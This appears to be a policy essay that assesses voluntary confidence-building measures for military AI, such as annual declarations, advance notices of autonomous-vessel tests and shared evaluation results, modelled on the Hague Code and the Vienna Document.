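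In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes building on a European agreement about military transparency. The 1990 version of that agreement already included inspections and yearly exchanges of military information, so it is a more intrusive model than the Code. Romansky draws lessons from the European Union's AI Act, which regulates civilian uses. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, suggests that governments could add new measures to the Political Declaration itself.

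The phrase "code of conduct" does appear elsewhere. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft that came out of two years of talks among Chinese, American and other experts. The experts wanted to find out whether the leading military powers might accept certain principles and limits on AI weapons, which is a different task from exchanging information.

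### The summits and the United Nations

The REAIM summits have produced their own voluntary texts. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a "call to action" at the first summit, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. China also recommended working through the UN, which its officials also prefer for missiles. About 60 countries endorsed the next text, the "Blueprint for Action", in Seoul in September 2024.

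Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its "Pathways to Action", Grantland and colleagues report. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, as well as Pakistan, which has never joined the Code. The United States and China declined to sign, and Russia, India and Israel are not on the list either.

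Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all members of the European Union, are also missing from the Spanish list. All five had endorsed the American Declaration, since Grantland and colleagues count every EU state among its signatories. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. That may explain why these five are missing, as they rely heavily on American protection, but the delegates did not name any of the five.

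China's reasons may resemble its objections to the Code. Jin, an analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, says China has doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and fears that the framework would lock in Western technological dominance.

The REAIM (2026) text from A Coruña is closer to the Code than the Political Declaration is. It has a section on voluntary confidence-building measures, which include sharing national policies and methods of legal review, exploring visits to facilities, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. The Code has rough equivalents of the first two in its annual declarations and its invitations to launch sites. But the A Coruña text sets no timetable for these measures, and it limits policy sharing and visits to what is "consistent with national security".

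The UN process has the widest membership and moves slowly. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, recognised that international law applies to military AI at every stage from research to review after use, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). The Secretary-General then collected governments' views in a report. A second resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to states and other groups. Afina attended five regional consultations during 2025 and found that many states preferred UN forums to initiatives outside the UN, as reported in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

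### Do voluntary principles stand in for binding rules?

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the Geneva exchanges, Human Rights Watch objects to the abstract language of "responsibility" in both the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts. It argues that this language is imprecise and "risks erasing the obligations that states already owe" under international law and obscuring where new rules are necessary. The group wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and a treaty on autonomous weapons.

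CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) reports a related criticism, that the Declaration never defines "responsible AI". The paper also warns that states may endorse a norm to improve their reputation or gain a place in the discussion, without changing their behavior.

According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths on too much reliance on AI. The Declaration's measures on testing, training and automation bias apply to this kind of use. But the Declaration gives other endorsing states no procedure for asking whether the United States followed these measures, whereas members of the Code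 can at least raise questions about one another's declarations.

Defenders of the Declaration answer that it does not weaken existing law. Its text says that military AI must comply with international law, and Steene and Jenks insist that existing obligations are unchanged. Defenders also present it as a first step. UNIDIR thought in 2020 that states would not negotiate a single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future, and that softer measures had better prospects in the short term. Horowitz and Kahn add that armies are already using these systems, so slow talks about binding rules could fall behind the technology they are meant to govern.

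The talks on autonomous weapons support the defenders' argument about timing. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged more than 120 states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). They agreed to develop rules by 2028 (AP, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) but, after opposition from the United States and Russia, left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

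A weak point in the defenders' argument is the assumption that powers unwilling to sign a treaty will accept a voluntary text. That was true of both the United States and China in February 2023. Three years later, neither would endorse a nonbinding document, and the United States had lost interest in the one it wrote. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain continue without them and take over the Declaration's practical assistance to other militaries. That would help armies that are only starting to use AI, but it would not restrain the two countries that lead in it.

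## Could annual declarations and advance notices work for military AI?

A government can write an annual policy statement about almost any technology. Advance notices are harder to adapt because they announce an event at a specific place and time, and much military AI involves no such event.

### What a state could declare

In *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief for CIGI, Marijan (2025) makes the proposal closest to the Code's annual declaration. States would report each year to an international registry, perhaps run by the UN, on their military AI doctrine, the types of system they are developing or deploying, their safety measures, and any accidents or near misses.

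A state could complete most of that form without revealing many secrets. On human control, it could say who may authorise force, whether a person must approve each target and who can halt a system. It could name the office that reviews new weapons for legality and give its testing standards without publishing the reviews or test results. For systems in service, it could follow the Code and list generic classes, such as armed uncrewed boats, while leaving out numbers and locations.

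A May 2024 UNIDIR survey gives some evidence of what governments would accept. Delegates from every UN regional group scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas reported the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study with the same title as the 2023 workshop proceedings. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Sharing good practice on testing scored 3.5 and 3.2, and publishing general information about legal reviews scored 3.0 and 3.3. Puscas calls the survey illustrative, and the differences are small, but delegates seem to have been most comfortable with the measures that would require the least of them.

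Policy statements are easy to obtain for the same reason. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs already says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". On a useful declaration form, states would specify which systems are relevant and whether control means approving each strike or only being able to call one off.

Accident reports would be the most valuable part of an annual declaration and the hardest to get. In her earlier framing paper, Puscas gives the example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. An annual report would come months too late to calm that neighbour, so states would also need a quick channel. Miotto points to the Vienna Document, under which a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident should explain it to the other participating states through a standing point of contact. He suggests that states also keep a shared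 record of AI incidents, with the location, the type of system and what went wrong.

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which the 2023 workshop left open. Its proceedings describe the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had misidentified the aircraft, and its commander was aggressive. An officer on a nearby ship had judged the aircraft correctly but deferred to the system. A government could honestly report such a case as human error rather than an AI incident.

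The Biological Weapons Convention shows how voluntary reporting can decay. Its members are supposed to exchange annual reports on laboratories, outbreaks and defence research, but UNIDIR's experts described the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, though Puscas reports that unwillingness is the bigger problem. States may also declare no major change while their biotechnology industry advances, or send wrong information because their agencies failed to coordinate. Marijan expects openness to spread as participating states pressure the rest, but China has stayed outside the Code for 24 years, which gives that expectation little support.

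### What would count as a launch?

Marijan also suggests that states notify one another of major tests or deployments of certain autonomous systems. UNIDIR's survey did not include notices of this kind, so its scores do not show whether governments would accept them.

A live test of uncrewed vehicles in shared sea or airspace is the closest match to a missile launch. It has a start time and a location, and foreign crews nearby could mistake it for an attack. Advance notice would also work for large exercises if states defined "large" by something outsiders can count. The 1999 Vienna Document, for instance, limits how often a state may hold exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. For military AI, states could set the threshold in uncrewed vehicles, since there is no unit for an amount of AI.

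Fielding a new class of system is a poor trigger for advance notice, because a drone already in service can gain new abilities through an overnight update. Miotto would borrow another practice from the Vienna Document, which requires members to show one another new types of major weapon. Without revealing the software, an army could show foreign officers an armoured vehicle that plans its own route. He thinks states might welcome the chance to show off, but visitors would then mostly see what works.

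### An invented example: fifty boats

In this invented example, a navy plans to test 50 autonomous boats in international waters near a rival's coast. Its notice, shown below, adapts the Code's four items.

| Item in the Code | The navy's notice | What the rival still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Generic class | 50 uncrewed boats, unarmed, each about 10 metres long | What the software can do, and whether the boats could carry weapons later |
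| Time window | 3 to 5 March, 06:00 to 18:00 UTC | Whether the navy will change the software during the test |
| Launch area | A rectangle of open sea, with the coordinates of its corners | Why the navy chose waters so close to the rival |
| Planned direction | North to south, no closer than 20 nautical miles to the coast | How a boat will react to a ship in its path or a lost radio link |

This notice would do much of what a launch notice does. The rival's radar crews could match 50 contacts to an announced test, and its patrols could keep clear. If a boat left the rectangle, the rival would know that something had gone wrong or that the navy had broken its word.

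The planned direction is less useful to know for a boat than for a missile, because a boat can turn at any moment, while a missile's payload coasts along a largely predictable path. The navy could also load new software an hour after sending the notice without making anything in the notice false or changing how the boats look on radar.

The notice should also come at least 24 hours ahead, the minimum that governments requested after China's July 2026 test. It should give a radio channel for reaching someone who can stop the boats, and include a promise about behaviour, for example that no boat will come within 500 metres of another vessel. The rival could measure a breach without knowing anything about the algorithm. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for a Washington think tank, propose such rules for autonomous vessels near other ships, but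 concede that an update could change the behaviour after a test, so good behaviour during the test would prove little about later behaviour.

The duty to notify in the first item should cover all uncrewed boats above a certain number, whether or not they are autonomous. If it covered only autonomous boats, a navy could skip the notice by saying that sailors ashore were steering, and outside observers could not tell whether that was true. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to verify than a ban on only the "smart" ones. The Code avoids a similar loophole by covering space launches as well as missiles.

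### What other states can detect

Satellites and radar can detect long-range missile launches, so a government that owns such sensors can check launch notices under the Code and expose false notices and failures to give notice. Most military AI leaves no comparable trace, which is the main weakness of the analogy.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) illustrates the difference with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that no equivalent tool exists for AI. Researchers are learning to trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence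 that all experts would accept.

Inspections alone would not solve the problem. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. They hope that continuous monitoring or functions built into hardware might eventually fix this weakness.

The contrast does less damage to the case for annual declarations. The Code asks governments to state their missile policies even though satellites cannot verify that those statements are true. The objection also does not rule out every advance notice, since radar can detect 50 boats. It applies most strongly to software that helps commanders choose targets, which may matter more than any boat but involves no launch for a foreign government to watch for. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target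 that an AI system recommended. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how typical this was. In a declaration, a government could at least state how much time operators must have for each target and what they must check.

Another difficulty is that AI has so many military uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all of them to a pledge by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. A declaration that covered them all would be filled with entries on maintenance scheduling and image processing, so states would do better to declare only systems that select targets, use force or operate close to foreign forces.

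Private companies also build much of the technology. If a supplier does not disclose a model's weaknesses, the defence ministry that bought it may not know about them and so cannot declare them. UNIDIR is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for such companies, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. Contracts that require suppliers to report faults and updates would probably do more than voluntary guidelines to keep ministries informed.

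Military AI software is also updated too often for a yearly declaration to track. The best solution is for states to declare their policies, which the Code's drafters asked for instead of missile programmes. A list of software versions would soon be out of date, but a rule that the armed forces retest a system after every major update could stand for years. Other governments could not confirm that the forces followed the rule, but after an accident they could ask whether that specific promise had been kept.

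### Sharing test results

States could also respond to the detection problem by exchanging evidence about the software itself. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) propose that governments share the results of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and of red teaming, in which testers try to make it cause harm. The states that had endorsed the Political Declaration would go first. The paper's precedent is Russia's continued missile notices to the United States during the war in Ukraine.

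The attraction is that a government could describe how a model behaves without revealing how it was built. Shoker and colleagues add that if a state had already disclosed a flaw, it would be more credible when it later blamed an accident on that flaw. A boat notice doesn't offer this advantage because it doesn't cover software.

The scheme would require common tests, well-funded testing bodies and some agreement about which risks matter. By 2024 Britain had given its AI safety institute £100 million, while the US Senate was discussing $10 million for the American one. The results would also be incomplete, because testers cannot try everything that a large model might do, and a rival would have to trust that the tested model was the one in service. Test results describe a system rather than announce an event, so they belong in a declaration, despite the comparison with missile notices. The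 United States has since neglected the agreement under which the results were to be exchanged.

The idea grew out of the 2023 workshop, which OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had organised. All four writers of the 2024 article contributed to the workshop's proceedings, and two of them worked at OpenAI. The participants had considered a longer list for the large general-purpose models of the GPT-4 generation:

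- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- "system cards" that set out a model's uses and limits
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint red teaming and crisis simulations
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

They recognised that rivals might exaggerate or understate what their models could do, and that outsiders would struggle to check a system card, so they wanted joint testing alongside the cards. Miotto doubts that states with advanced military AI would publish its flaws, since an enemy could exploit them. He would start with hardware and where a state deploys it. He argues that if a drone with AI navigation appears on a border, the neighbour may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works.

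### Codes that would set limits

The draft code from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue would call for restrictions as well as information. The participants were American, Chinese, European and Latin American academics and former officials, some with experience in intelligence or weapons design. They met discreetly so they could set aside public positions, and they hoped to find common limits before AI weapons became too widespread to restrict. The centre's summary, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, claims only that the experts thought such restrictions worth considering. Governments would still have to accept limits on their own forces, and they would have the same trouble checking compliance with many of those limits.

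UNIDIR's list also included a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Puscas thinks some states may have hesitated to support it because they want a treaty and feared that a voluntary code would weaken their case for one.

*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford 2026) uses the Hague Code as the model for a code on the systems that governments use to command nuclear forces. This narrow scope helps, but Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe what AI does inside such a system. A code of this kind could include declarations about AI, but it would have no obvious counterpart to the Hague Code's advance notice of launches.

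### Should the United States and China go first?

Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop disagreed about where to begin. Some noted that confidence-building measures have usually been agreements between adversaries, and that talks go better once the parties have a specific use in mind. Others feared that small groups would adopt local standards that would be impossible to widen later. There was little support for a new global forum. A UN expert group on the subject scored 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact, the lowest marks in the survey. Yang reported in the South China Morning Post that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, has since told an audience in Beijing that a global convention is unlikely soon.

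There is a strong case for starting advance notices with the United States and China. Their forces operate close to each other in the western Pacific, and two states can agree on a deadline and a precise list of vehicles more easily than 145 can. China already accepts such terms for missiles in its agreement with Russia.

Some groundwork exists for AI as well. American and Chinese experts have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks and begin an official dialogue on AI.

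The history of their hotline is less encouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The 2023 workshop's proceedings cite one possible explanation, which is that Chinese officers see such channels as a disadvantage because the channels make American risk-taking seem normal. A notice requires less than a hotline does, because the sender chooses when to send it and nobody has to answer the telephone in a crisis.

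A notice between only two states would leave out Japan, the Philippines and others whose ships might meet the boats first. The sender could copy it to every coastal state near the test area. Marijan regards US–China measures as urgent but also suggests regional talks on autonomous vessels in the South China Sea. Those talks could settle who should receive the notices.

A group of willing states could begin making voluntary annual declarations on military AI without waiting for the two powers, although the other states would most want to read those two countries' declarations. Declarations take little effort, and even a country that buys all its military AI has a policy to report. Between 2013 and 2016, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes both the United States and Russia, adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of doctrine.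 Cyber weapons, like military AI, are software that outsiders cannot see, so secrecy need not prevent rivals from agreeing to describe their policies.
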